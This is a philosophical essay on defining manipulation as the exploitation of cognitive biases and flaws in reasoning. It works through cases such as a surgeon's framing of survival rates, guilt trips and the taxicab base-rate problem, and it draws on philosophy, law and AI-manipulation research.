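# Defining manipulation as the exploitation of cognitive biases, and the standard of good reasoning this requires

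## What the definition says and the question it raises

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that philosophers usually contrast with both rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which uses force or threats. Philosophers disagree about what manipulators do instead. According to one family of definitions, influence is manipulative when it works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting flaws in it. Philosophers, legal scholars and, more recently, AI developers have used versions of this idea. Anyone who applies it must be able to say what counts as a flaw in reasoning, and people disagree about that on some subjects.

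Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to agree to an operation that nine in ten patients survive. She can say that the survival rate is 90% or that the mortality rate is 10%, and she chooses the survival rate because she believes that patients who hear it agree more often. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) gives some support for this belief. In the study, 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation therapy. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying. Because the choices were imagined, the result is only a rough guide to what real patients do. The effect among physicians suggests that medical training does not remove it.

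Has the surgeon manipulated her patient? She has told him nothing false, and she may well be right that the operation is best for him. Yet she chose her words for an effect that has nothing to do with the operation's merits. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), discusses this case under "nudges", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to choose better. Noggle reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

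One defence of the surgeon is that she has to say something. Any figure she gives will be a survival figure or a mortality figure, and if she gives both, one must come first. Noggle replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where everyone is bound to bump into someone. The man takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. This reply seems right, but it does not establish that the surgeon has done anything that needs excusing.

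### Two questions about manipulation

Influence, the broadest term, is anything one party (the influencer) does that changes what another (the target) believes, feels or chooses. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which they split into rational persuasion and manipulation. They define rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), says coercion involves the threat or use of force, though he is willing to stretch the word to cover an employer who threatens to fire anyone who won't work on Saturdays. He also observes that coercion is usually open, so nobody is fooled. He gives the standard definition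 of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A deceiver can do this without making a false statement, for instance by selling an air ticket for "just $199" without mentioning the extra fees.

The surgeon does not coerce her patient, and she does not seem to deceive him. Her approach is closest to rational persuasion, since the survival rate is relevant and a good reason to have the operation. But "90% survival" and "10% mortality" state the same fact. If more patients agree when they hear the first wording, something other than a reason produces the extra agreement.

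That alone does not make her a manipulator. A person who dresses up for a job interview also hopes for an advantage that no reason supports, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it would be odd to call this manipulation. So some influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is innocent, and a definition has to distinguish it from manipulation. Noggle separates the identification question of which forms of influence are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong.

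The two questions are easy to confuse because the word "manipulation" already implies criticism. Defining it as wrongful influence would answer part of both at once, but nobody could then use the definition to find out whether the surgeon did wrong, because they would have to know that already to apply it. For a related reason, the philosopher Allen Wood, whom Noggle quotes, prefers that such words refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then be grounds for condemning it. Sunstein also defines manipulation first and judges it afterwards. He writes that a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health, and that the act might be good.

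Still, an answer to one question limits the answers available to the other. If every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong all things considered, then dressing up for an interview would always be wrong, which few people will accept. A less extreme position is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Noggle's test case is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On the *pro tanto* view he acts rightly, but it would have been better to learn the location without manipulating her.

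Defining manipulation as the exploitation of flaws in reasoning is an attempt to answer the identification question of what counts as manipulation. A person can accept or reject the definition and remain undecided about how bad manipulation is.

### Process and outcome

Process accounts define manipulation only by how the influence works on the target, while outcome accounts make harm, or likely harm, part of the definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) places the European Union's AI Act among the outcome accounts, because Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives a mixed definition, which requires that the target fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, and that this happen in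 ways typically or likely not in the target's self-interest.

Suppose the operation was the patient's best option, that he agreed because of the wording, and that he recovered. On an outcome account the surgeon did not manipulate him, but on a process account she may have, because the good result does not change how she got his consent. The main attraction of process accounts is that they allow us to condemn manipulation that benefits its target. Noggle makes the corresponding point about wrongness. If harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, manipulation that helped its target could never be even *pro tanto* wrong. Most people find that implausible, and he knows of few if any defenders of the view. He notes that people who argue about nudges do not consider the matter settled once someone has pointed out that nudges benefit the people nudged.

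That argument is about the evaluation question, but it also matters for the definition. If the definition required harm, it would exclude the well-meaning surgeon's conduct from manipulation before anyone had asked whether she did wrong.

Harm can also come without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The persuasion is rational even though the outcome is bad. Akbulut and colleagues combine the two observations. They define manipulation as always involving a harm of process, because it fails to respect the target's capacity to deliberate. It also involves a harm of outcome if it changes the target's mind in a way that goes against the target's interests. Focusing on process is also practical, because developers can observe how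 an AI system tries to influence people before they can observe what happens to those people.

Outcome accounts have one advantage, a familiar method for deciding cases. They judge whether an act harmed someone by comparing how she fares with how she would have fared without it. Carroll and colleagues discuss this comparison in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), along with the example of organ-donor forms. Changing which answer is the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people find it an effort to change a default. One might call this beneficial manipulation, or call it harmful anyway because it overrides deliberation. Choosing between those descriptions requires a view about what deliberation ought to be like, because counting the lives that the extra organs save cannot decide the matter. A process account has to supply that view.

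### Bias, heuristic and standard

From here on, this report discusses one process account, the bias-exploitation definition, which counts influence as manipulative when it works through flaws in the target's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues give a version for AI systems, in which outputs are manipulative if they are likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in ways likely to degrade the users' decision-making. Three terms need defining before anyone can apply such a definition.

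A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a standard of good reasoning. For example, people who have put money into a failing project tend to carry on with it because of what they have already spent. Because such errors are systematic, an influencer can predict them and plan to exploit them, which isn't possible with random slips.

A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut that saves effort and may or may not lead to error. For example, a person asked which of two foreign cities is larger may pick the one whose name she recognises. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that relying on recognition is rational when recognition correlates with what one wants to know, and people do tend to have heard of large cities. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* gives the usual account of biases as the systematic errors to which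 heuristics may lead. Exploiting a heuristic therefore does not necessarily mean exploiting a flaw, even though definitions like the one above mention heuristics and biases in a single phrase.

A *standard of good reasoning* is a set of norms for judging whether a way of forming beliefs or making choices is correct or mistaken. For example, under probability theory it is a mistake to consider two things together more likely than either of them alone.

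A standard is easy to overlook when everyone shares it. The investor in the failing project is making a mistake only if money already spent should have no weight in deciding what to do next. The term "sunk cost fallacy" therefore contains a judgement about what he ought to have done. Most people who think about that standard accept it, so the term seems only to describe what he did.

### The argument

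From these definitions one can build an argument in five steps.

1. On the bias-exploitation definition, influence is manipulative when it exploits a flaw in the target's reasoning.
2. A flaw in reasoning is a departure from a standard of good reasoning.
3. Applying the definition therefore requires a standard.
4. In moral and philosophical matters, people dispute what the standard is.
5. In those matters, nobody can apply the definition without taking a side.

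Suppose a charity notices that donors give more when they see a photograph of one named child and aren't told how many other children are in the same position, so it designs its appeal that way. If good moral reasoning weighs every life equally, the charity is exploiting a flaw in how donors reason. But if good moral reasoning includes responding to particular people, the photograph may have helped donors respond to what matters. We apparently have to decide which view is right before we can say whether the charity manipulates its donors.

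The evidence on step 1 comes mostly from cases. Nagging and peer pressure look manipulative, but neither obviously works through a faulty belief or an inappropriate emotion. If the definition fails to fit them, a rival process account may do better, though it may also have difficulty specifying a standard of good reasoning. Some accounts say that manipulation interferes with our response to reasons, and Noggle asks which reasons they mean, listing objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the candidates.

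Step 2 involves a long dispute in psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded the modern study of biases, held that a rational person's preferences should not change when the same options are described differently. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, denies that this is a general norm of rational behaviour, so on his view the surgeon's patient may not have made a mistake.

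Step 3 would fail if one could detect flaws without an outside standard, for example by inferring from people's behaviour alone both what they want and where they go wrong. Formal results on inferring goals from behaviour are relevant here, as is the experience of legislators and AI testers, who work with approximate definitions and may need less than a full standard. Where a standard is needed, there is also the question of whose it should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Sarah Skwire's criticism of *Phishing for Phools*, in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Skwire suggests that they inferred manipulation from choices that they themselves considered irrational, and she sees in this a contempt for the decisions of people poorer than Akerlof and Shiller.

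Step 4 depends on whether moral theories disagree only in their conclusions or also about which patterns of thought are mistakes. The problem is harder in philosophy, because what makes a philosophical argument good is itself a philosophical question.

Even with that much disagreement, step 5 might not follow. Some influence may count as manipulative under every standard that anyone defends, and the parties might agree to accept the target's own verdict after full information and time to reflect. Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have run into the same difficulty in practice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* says that finding a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them is an unsolved problem. An Alignment Forum post, *how much can value learning be disentangled*,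 goes further and denies that there is any boundary between manipulation and explanation, though it allows that extreme forms of manipulation can still be told apart from explanation.

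## How influence can bypass or exploit a person's reasoning

The bias-exploitation definition is one version of the idea that a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning. The versions range from those about influence that never enters a person's deliberation to those about influence that enters it openly and makes it worse. The surgeon's patient is a useful test for all of them, because he listens to the surgeon, thinks about what she says and then decides.

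### Influence that skips deliberation

If subliminal advertising worked as people commonly imagine, it would be a clear case of manipulation and would literally bypass reasoning. A cinema would show the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience would buy Coke without ever considering whether they wanted one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle says that the popular picture of such techniques, and of hypnosis and conditioning, almost certainly exaggerates their power.

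In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the philosopher Moti Gorin (2014) describes the rational capacities that an influence might bypass. These let people revise their beliefs in line with basic logic, weigh options against their beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values to new information, and act on their judgement of what they have most reason to do. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele in which a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder. The dean hires psychologists, who bypass Beth's rational capacities by brainwashing her into being a productive scholar and removing the values that held her back.

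The philosopher Eric Cave distinguishes a person's conscious "concerns" from motives that operate without her being aware of them, and he calls influence through the unconscious motives "motive manipulation". An example would be a perfume advertisement that worked on a desire the buyer did not know she had. Cave does not claim that all manipulation is like this.

Most of what people call manipulation engages the target's deliberation. Noggle begins his encyclopedia entry with ten everyday tactics, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. None of them completely bypasses deliberation. A woman whose friend threatens to sulk if she goes away for the weekend can still deliberate about whether to put up with the sulking.

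Some tactics even depend on the target's ability to reason. Gorin imagines a politician who privately doubts all religious claims but quotes Scripture in his speeches to win over religious conservatives. The politician expects them to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. The tactic would fail if they could not draw that inference.

### Influence hidden from the target

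On a weaker reading of "bypass", manipulation gets past a person's conscious reasoning because she does not notice it. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981, in which the target does not know, or does not understand, how someone is influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend the best-known version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. Their full definition adds that the manipulator acts intentionally and influences the target "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities".

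Susser and colleagues use the definition to distinguish manipulative nudges from other nudges. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they encourage people to slow down and think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it is meant to work outside the customer's awareness and takes advantage of a bias. They add that a greater benefit might still justify the placement.

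The surgeon's choice of words is harder to classify, because little about it is secret. Her patient hears every word and may know that she favours the operation, but he doesn't know that he might have refused if she had given the mortality rate. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk asks what has to be hidden, and suggests the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was produced as possible answers. The surgeon counts as a manipulator only if the mechanism is what has to be hidden. But people seldom know the mechanism by which a good argument persuades them either. A hidden mechanism therefore cannot be enough, and the clause about exploiting vulnerabilities has to separate the surgeon from someone who argues well. Cognitive biases are among these vulnerabilities. Susser and colleagues describe them as "unreliable mental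 shortcuts", and calling them unreliable implies a standard of good reasoning.

Some manipulation also seems to involve no concealment. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York, a city her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk also discusses Gorin's example of a man competing for a promotion who tries to get his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he makes no secret of what he is doing. She gives in after a stressful event.

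Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilt-tripping and temptation are usually attempts at covert influence that did not stay hidden. Once a person knows that someone is trying to influence her, they say, she can take this into account in her decision like any other consideration. On their view, someone who often tempts others openly may be manipulative, but he has manipulated a person only if she was unaware of what he was doing.

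Klenk objects that whether a person manipulates someone should depend on what that person does, not on what the target notices. He adds that if targets could prevent manipulation by spotting it, we might have to blame victims for not looking harder. Neither point seems decisive to me as stated, because deception also succeeds only if the target is taken in, and we do not usually blame people for believing lies.

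The examples are stronger evidence. Janice can see exactly what Mike is doing, and seeing it does not stop her from feeling guilty.

Others have suggested that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. This view fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but not a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, since they know what she wants.

### Influence that makes deliberation worse

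The philosopher Joseph Raz drops the requirement that manipulation be concealed. He writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this approach, an influence on someone's deliberation can be open and still be manipulative, as long as it is non-rational. Mike's guilt trip and the surgeon's wording therefore both count as manipulative.

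Much innocent influence is also non-rational. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may give a well-informed smoker no new information, and it works by frightening or disgusting him, yet such warnings are not obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks us to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and may be relying more on feelings than on facts. An applicant who dresses up for an interview also hopes for a non-rational effect.

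Noggle presents a dilemma for defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypassing reason" means leaving deliberation out completely, the definition excludes most real manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition includes health warnings and wearing a suit to an interview. Counting some appeals to emotion as rational persuasion could avoid the dilemma, but then one has to say which appeals count, and Noggle points out that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

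Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo has a similar account, on which manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to reasons. Hanna's proposal deals with the health warnings because a smoker who knows the statistics but never thinks about them may deliberate better after seeing the photograph, if it leads him to give the risk roughly the weight it deserves. If the photograph made him believe that one cigarette would kill him, he would deliberate worse. Hanna's condition distinguishes these two cases, but applying it requires a prior view about how much weight the risk deserves.

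### How exploitation works

Exploiting someone's reasoning is different from bypassing it, although many definitions conflate the two. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, list the exploitation of heuristics and biases as one way of circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Yet exploitation works through that capacity, which bypassing leaves unused. Read strictly, the bias-exploitation definition excludes even subliminal advertising, since a person who does no reasoning makes no mistake in it. This is a reason for a complete definition to mention both, as does the view that Gorin criticises and calls the "Bypass or Subvert View".

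One of Gorin's cases shows how influence can exploit a person's reasoning. Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life, and she believes that nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile. Her doctor has already decided against the treatment because it would use scarce resources that could help someone else. Because he would rather not upset her by saying so, he gets her to refuse it herself in four steps.

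1. He predicts a pattern of response. He expects the mortality rate to put her off, as the survival rate would not.
2. He supplies the trigger, telling her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive.
3. Her own reasoning produces the result. She considers the figure, decides that the treatment is too risky and turns it down.
4. The trigger would not have moved a better reasoner, who would have noticed that 90% survive and given the same answer under either wording.

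The first three steps are psychological claims that experiments can test. They are not enough for exploitation, because they also describe a good deal of influence that involves no mistake in reasoning. A mathematics teacher may predict that a pupil will give up a false conjecture on seeing a counterexample, write one on the board and wait for the pupil to work out the rest. The philosopher Carol Rovane gives an example involving deception in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). You always take your umbrella when your housemates take theirs. Someone who knows this removes your housemates' umbrellas from the stand, so you infer that your housemates have taken them, and you take yours. The person has predicted your response and triggered it by deceiving you, but your inference was sensible.

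The fourth step requires a standard of good reasoning because it compares Ms Jackson with a better reasoner, and experiments on how patients respond cannot by themselves establish what counts as better reasoning. Gorin bases the comparison on Ms Jackson's own beliefs, values and preferences. Given how much she values medical treatment, it is plausibly irrational for her to refuse it because of how the doctor presented the figures. This standard is modest because it only concerns whether her reasoning serves her own ends. Someone might still dispute that her refusal is irrational if patients can reasonably take a doctor's choice of wording as advice.

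In Gorin's next case, whether one person exploits another's mistake depends on the standard used to judge reasoning. Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Judged by his own beliefs and values, Jacques has made no mistake for James to exploit. If we instead judge his reasoning by the reasons there really are, whether or not he recognises them, we may say that he was wrong to think a life without God not worth living, and that James took advantage of this mistake.

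The fourth step is about what causes the target's choice, even if a better reasoner might have made the same one. Gorin imagines a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that accords with her considered judgement but that her illness makes difficult. The patient makes the choice that good reasoning would have led her to, but she makes it because of the doctor's wording. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing even *pro tanto* wrong.

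### Testing the definition

A definition of manipulation can go wrong by including innocent influence or by excluding manipulation. The bias-exploitation definition seems to include innocent influence when it is applied to a job candidate who wears a suit to an interview. He is arguably hoping that the interviewer will make a predictable error, so the definition seems to count him as a manipulator. A defender could reply that everyone dresses up for interviews, so the candidate is only avoiding the bad impression he would make in a tracksuit. This reply helps with the suit, but not with every case in which someone smiles charmingly to make a good impression.

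The cases of the second kind are more serious. Gorin argues that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice, makes true claims you can easily check and criticises other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She adopts whatever other policies the polls favour, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters had good reasons to support them and acted on those reasons.

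If Gorin is right that these people are manipulators, manipulation does not require a flaw in the target's reasoning. One might answer that both of them conceal their motives, and that we object to the deception. That seems true of the man with the planned lie, but it does not support the definition, because a deceived person can reason impeccably from what she has been told. Green is a less convincing example, because politicians often adopt popular policies to win, and some people will think her calculating but not manipulative.

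*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives a case closer to ordinary argument. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to be wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, so she avoids mentioning them. Everything she does say is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

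Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and sets five conditions for it. The persuader must be trying to convince someone of a thesis, and she must believe the thesis is true and justified. She must know of accurate information that the other person might regard as important evidence against it, and she must deliberately withhold that information because she fears it will mislead him. He must also have no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. The last condition excuses salespeople and openly hostile debaters, because nobody expects them to present both sides. Breakey also excuses a persuader who concentrates on her strongest points because time is short, though this excuse weakens if the conversation goes on long enough.

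Bob makes no mistake with the information he has. In Anna's view, she is preventing a mistake by withholding facts that would lead him to reason badly. The bias-exploitation definition therefore does not count her conduct as manipulation, and someone who shares her view of the facts might describe it as protecting Bob from a bias. Breakey's conditions avoid this result because they refer to what Bob might regard as important evidence, so applying them does not require settling whether the facts about fetal development are relevant to the ethics of abortion.

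Nagging raises a different problem, because a parent who buys a teenager a phone to end weeks of nagging may have sensibly judged that peace is worth the money. Noggle argues in his own theory, the Mistake Account, that pressure works when the target acts akratically, which means against her own better judgement. Some parents who give in do act this way and soon regret it. But others act on their judgement that peace is worth the money, and it seems odd that the teenager should have manipulated only the weak-willed parents. Noggle says it remains to be seen whether this part of his theory will convince people.

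Guilt trips fit the definition better, but only when the guilt is excessive. If Janice feels guiltier than her actions warrant, Mike has exploited a faulty emotion. But Mike thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents so much. To decide whether he has exploited a flaw, we have to decide how guilty an adult should feel about going to New York when it worries her parents.

### Not caring about reasons

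Klenk avoids these problems by looking at the influencer instead of the target. Klenk argued in 2021 that a person acts manipulatively if and only if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing so. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

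On this account, someone can care whether the target *has* good reasons and still manipulate them. Klenk says that parents and the designers of nudges often care about this, but choose their methods because they work. The surgeon believes that the operation is best for her patient. But if she would have used whichever wording got more agreement, she still counts as manipulating him, whether or not his reasoning is flawed.

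The account also covers Green, who gives voters good arguments only because they win votes, and the teenager, who does not care whether her nagging shows her parents why she needs a phone. Klenk thinks it covers Mike too, but this is less clear. Mike believes that his daughter's guilt would be appropriate, so he may be trying to show her what he takes to be a reason to stay at home. It is even less clear that the account covers Anna, because she chooses her arguments for the reasons they reveal in favor of her conclusion, and Klenk's second condition does not mention reasons against it.

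The following table applies five of the accounts to six tactics. The column on flaws stands for the bias-exploitation definition.

| Tactic | Skips deliberation | Hidden from the target | Non-rational | Exploits a flaw in reasoning | Disregards whether it reveals reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertisement, as imagined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as no reasoning takes place | Yes |
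| The surgeon's choice of the survival rate | No | Yes, in its mechanism | Yes | Yes, if the wording should make no difference | Yes, if she chose it only for its effect |
| Graphic health warning with no new information | No | No | Yes | Depends on how much weight the risk deserves | Depends on why the designer chose it |
| The teenager's nagging | No | No | Unclear, as peace is a reason | Only if the parent acts against her better judgement | Yes |
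| Mike's guilt trip | No | No | Yes | Only if the guilt is excessive | Unclear |
| Anna's silence about counter-evidence | No | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |

Most of the answers about flaws depend on judging how the target ought to think or feel, while the answers in Klenk's column depend mainly on facts about the influencer. Those facts may be hard to discover, but they are less open to philosophical dispute.

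Despite this advantage, the definition counts a great many people as manipulators. Klenk accepts that it covers "very many economic interactions", because sellers do not usually aim to reveal their customers' reasons for buying. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. This does not trouble him, because he does not treat manipulation as bad by definition. But anyone who wants the word to pick out a suspect kind of influence must then ask which manipulation is suspect. Noggle makes the same complaint about morally neutral definitions in general, saying that they move the problem without solving it.

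Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames the account from "carelessness" to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. He also widens it to cover influence that nobody specifically intended. The test is now whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of method. His example is YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, which a system selects to keep people watching, whether or not a video gives them any reason to watch it.

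Klenk's account still contains the word "reasons", which may bring back the standard of good reasoning. He acknowledges that the ideal to which manipulators are indifferent needs to be specified in more detail. Suppose "reasons" means whatever the influencer believes to be reasons. Then two fundraisers could use the same photograph of one named child, and only one of them might be a manipulator. The first believes that the child's face helps donors see what is at stake, while the second thinks it is a trick that brings in more money. We can tell them apart without deciding how donors ought to reason, which is an advantage over the bias-exploitation definition.

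On the same reading, however, bad standards can keep a person's influence from counting as manipulation. A salesman who has convinced himself that fear of missing out is an excellent reason to buy could frighten customers without manipulating them. One can avoid this by taking "reasons" to mean the reasons there really are, but then we have to decide whether fear of missing out is a reason before we can tell whether the salesman was trying to reveal reasons.

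The generous reading applies to a recommendation system only if the system has beliefs about what counts as a reason. Klenk suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. Anyone making that comparison for YouTube needs a standard for deciding what would give a viewer a reason to watch the next video.

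## Why calling a pattern of thought a bias requires a standard

Psychologists' catalogues of cognitive biases already contain standards of good reasoning, so anyone who applies the bias-exploitation definition by looking up a tactic in them is relying on those standards. *A table of biases*, a University of Pennsylvania resource for students of judgement and decision making, lists each bias beside the "normative model" that it violates. The model for errors in syllogisms is logic. Some other entries give probability theory, or "invariance", the principle that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. Without these models, the table would give no reason to call the patterns it lists biases.

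The claim that people are biased in some way combines four claims.

1. **Pattern.** People respond to a certain kind of problem in a regular way.
2. **Norm.** Some norm of reasoning makes a different response correct.
3. **Fit.** The norm applies to the problem as those people understood it.
4. **Obligation.** They ought to meet the norm, given the time, memory and information they have.

For the investor in the failing project, the pattern is that people tend to carry on, and the norm is that money already spent should not affect the decision. The norm fits his problem if his goal is to make as much money as possible from now on, but perhaps not if he wants to keep a reputation for finishing what he starts. He is at fault only if someone in his position could reasonably have been expected to see that the norm applied to his decision.

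Experiments can show that people think in a certain pattern. They can also show what people took a question to mean, which helps determine whether a given standard of reasoning applies to it. But experiments alone cannot establish the standard or show that people ought to follow it.

### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". Kishore (2024) explains in a review of the book that Kelly means genuine norms, not conventional or statistical ones. Kishore's example is an Uber driver who cancels every booking from a black woman. If all the other drivers in the city did the same, he would be statistically normal but still biased, because he would be violating a moral norm. So we cannot find the relevant norm by observing what most people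 do.

Kelly's account also explains why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations. Anna, who hid facts about fetal development from Bob, thought he would give them too much weight. Bob might say that she gives them too little. Each accusation would rely on a different view of how much the facts matter, so Anna and Bob could agree on how each of them reasons and still disagree about who is biased. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) notes that the account also helps explain why people find more bias in others than in themselves, because they judge both by their own norms.

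Kelly's account of bias as a systematic departure from a norm faces counterexamples. Nobody would call a person biased for always mispronouncing "Gödel". A reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams. He seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly answers that he is offering an explication, meaning a clearer replacement for an everyday concept, which may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks Kelly's account departs too far, because it would also count people who keep making the same mistake in logic as biased.

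This dispute makes little difference to manipulation, because the bias-exploitation definition requires a predictable mistake, whatever we call it. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer always makes the same mistake in long division can exploit that mistake.

Johnson and Louise Antony defend a rival, functional account, on which a bias is whatever leads a mind to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above. This can make shading on a flat page look like a bump or a hollow, but the assumption usually helps us see correctly. In machine learning, "inductive bias" similarly refers to the assumptions an algorithm needs to generalise from its data.

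Biases in this sense are neither good nor bad. If the bias-exploitation definition covered all of them, an artist who shaded a disc to make it look like a sphere would be manipulating everyone who saw it. So would anyone who gave people evidence and relied on them to generalise from it. The definition must therefore cover only bad biases, and Johnson accepts that the functional account needs a further theory to identify them. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), replies that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood in terms of evidence that fits several conclusions. The definition needs norms whichever of them is right about what "bias" means.

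### The taxicab problem

Kahneman and Tversky's taxicab problem shows how much can depend on the choice of norm. A cab hits a pedestrian at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests under similar conditions show she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

Many people answer 80%. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a much lower figure. Imagine 100 such accidents, with cabs of each colour involved in proportion to their numbers. Fifteen of the cabs are blue, and the witness correctly calls 12 of them blue. Eighty-five are green, and she mistakenly calls 17 of them blue. She therefore says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. In symbols,

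P(blue | she says "blue") = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41.

People who answer 80% seem to have ignored the base rate, which is the proportion of cabs that are blue.

Suppose the pedestrian sues the company that owns the blue cabs, and the court will find for him if his claim is more likely true than not. The jurors have heard both figures. His lawyer mentions only the witness in her closing speech, expecting the jurors to forget the base rate. If they come to believe the probability is 80%, she wins a case she would have lost at 41%, and she seems to have done so by exploiting a bias.

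This is exploitation only if the jurors have heard the base rate. If nobody had told them, they could not be blamed for leaving it out. The advocate would then be withholding evidence from people who reason well with what they have, which is closer to Anna's conduct.

Even when the jurors know both figures, the 39 points depend on how one applies the norm. The calculation assumes that blue cabs cause accidents in proportion to their numbers. A juror who thinks the blue company works mostly at night, or mostly in that part of town, should start from a different probability, and Bayes' rule will then give her a different answer.

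| Starting probability that the cab was blue | Correct answer by Bayes' rule | Advocate's gain if jurors believe 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, the share of cabs in the city | 41% | 39 points |
| 30%, if blue cabs have twice their share of such accidents | 63% | 17 points |
| 50%, if half of such accidents involve blue cabs | 80% | None |

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that the base rate, the mix of cabs in the city, was irrelevant because it had no causal influence on whether the witness saw this cab correctly. He concluded that jurors who know that a fifth of her statements about colour are false are right to put the chance that this one is false at a fifth.

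Cohen's argument depends partly on what "right 80% of the time" means. In the 100 accidents, the witness makes 80 true statements, but she is right 68 of the 71 times she says "green" and only 12 of the 29 times she says "blue". The jurors know which colour she named, so using her overall average seems a mistake. Someone who bet that she was right whenever she said "blue", at odds that assumed an 80% chance, would lose money over the 100 accidents. If the proportions of blue and green cabs in the city are a good guide to the proportions in such accidents, the argument for using Bayes' rule seems to me stronger than Cohen's.

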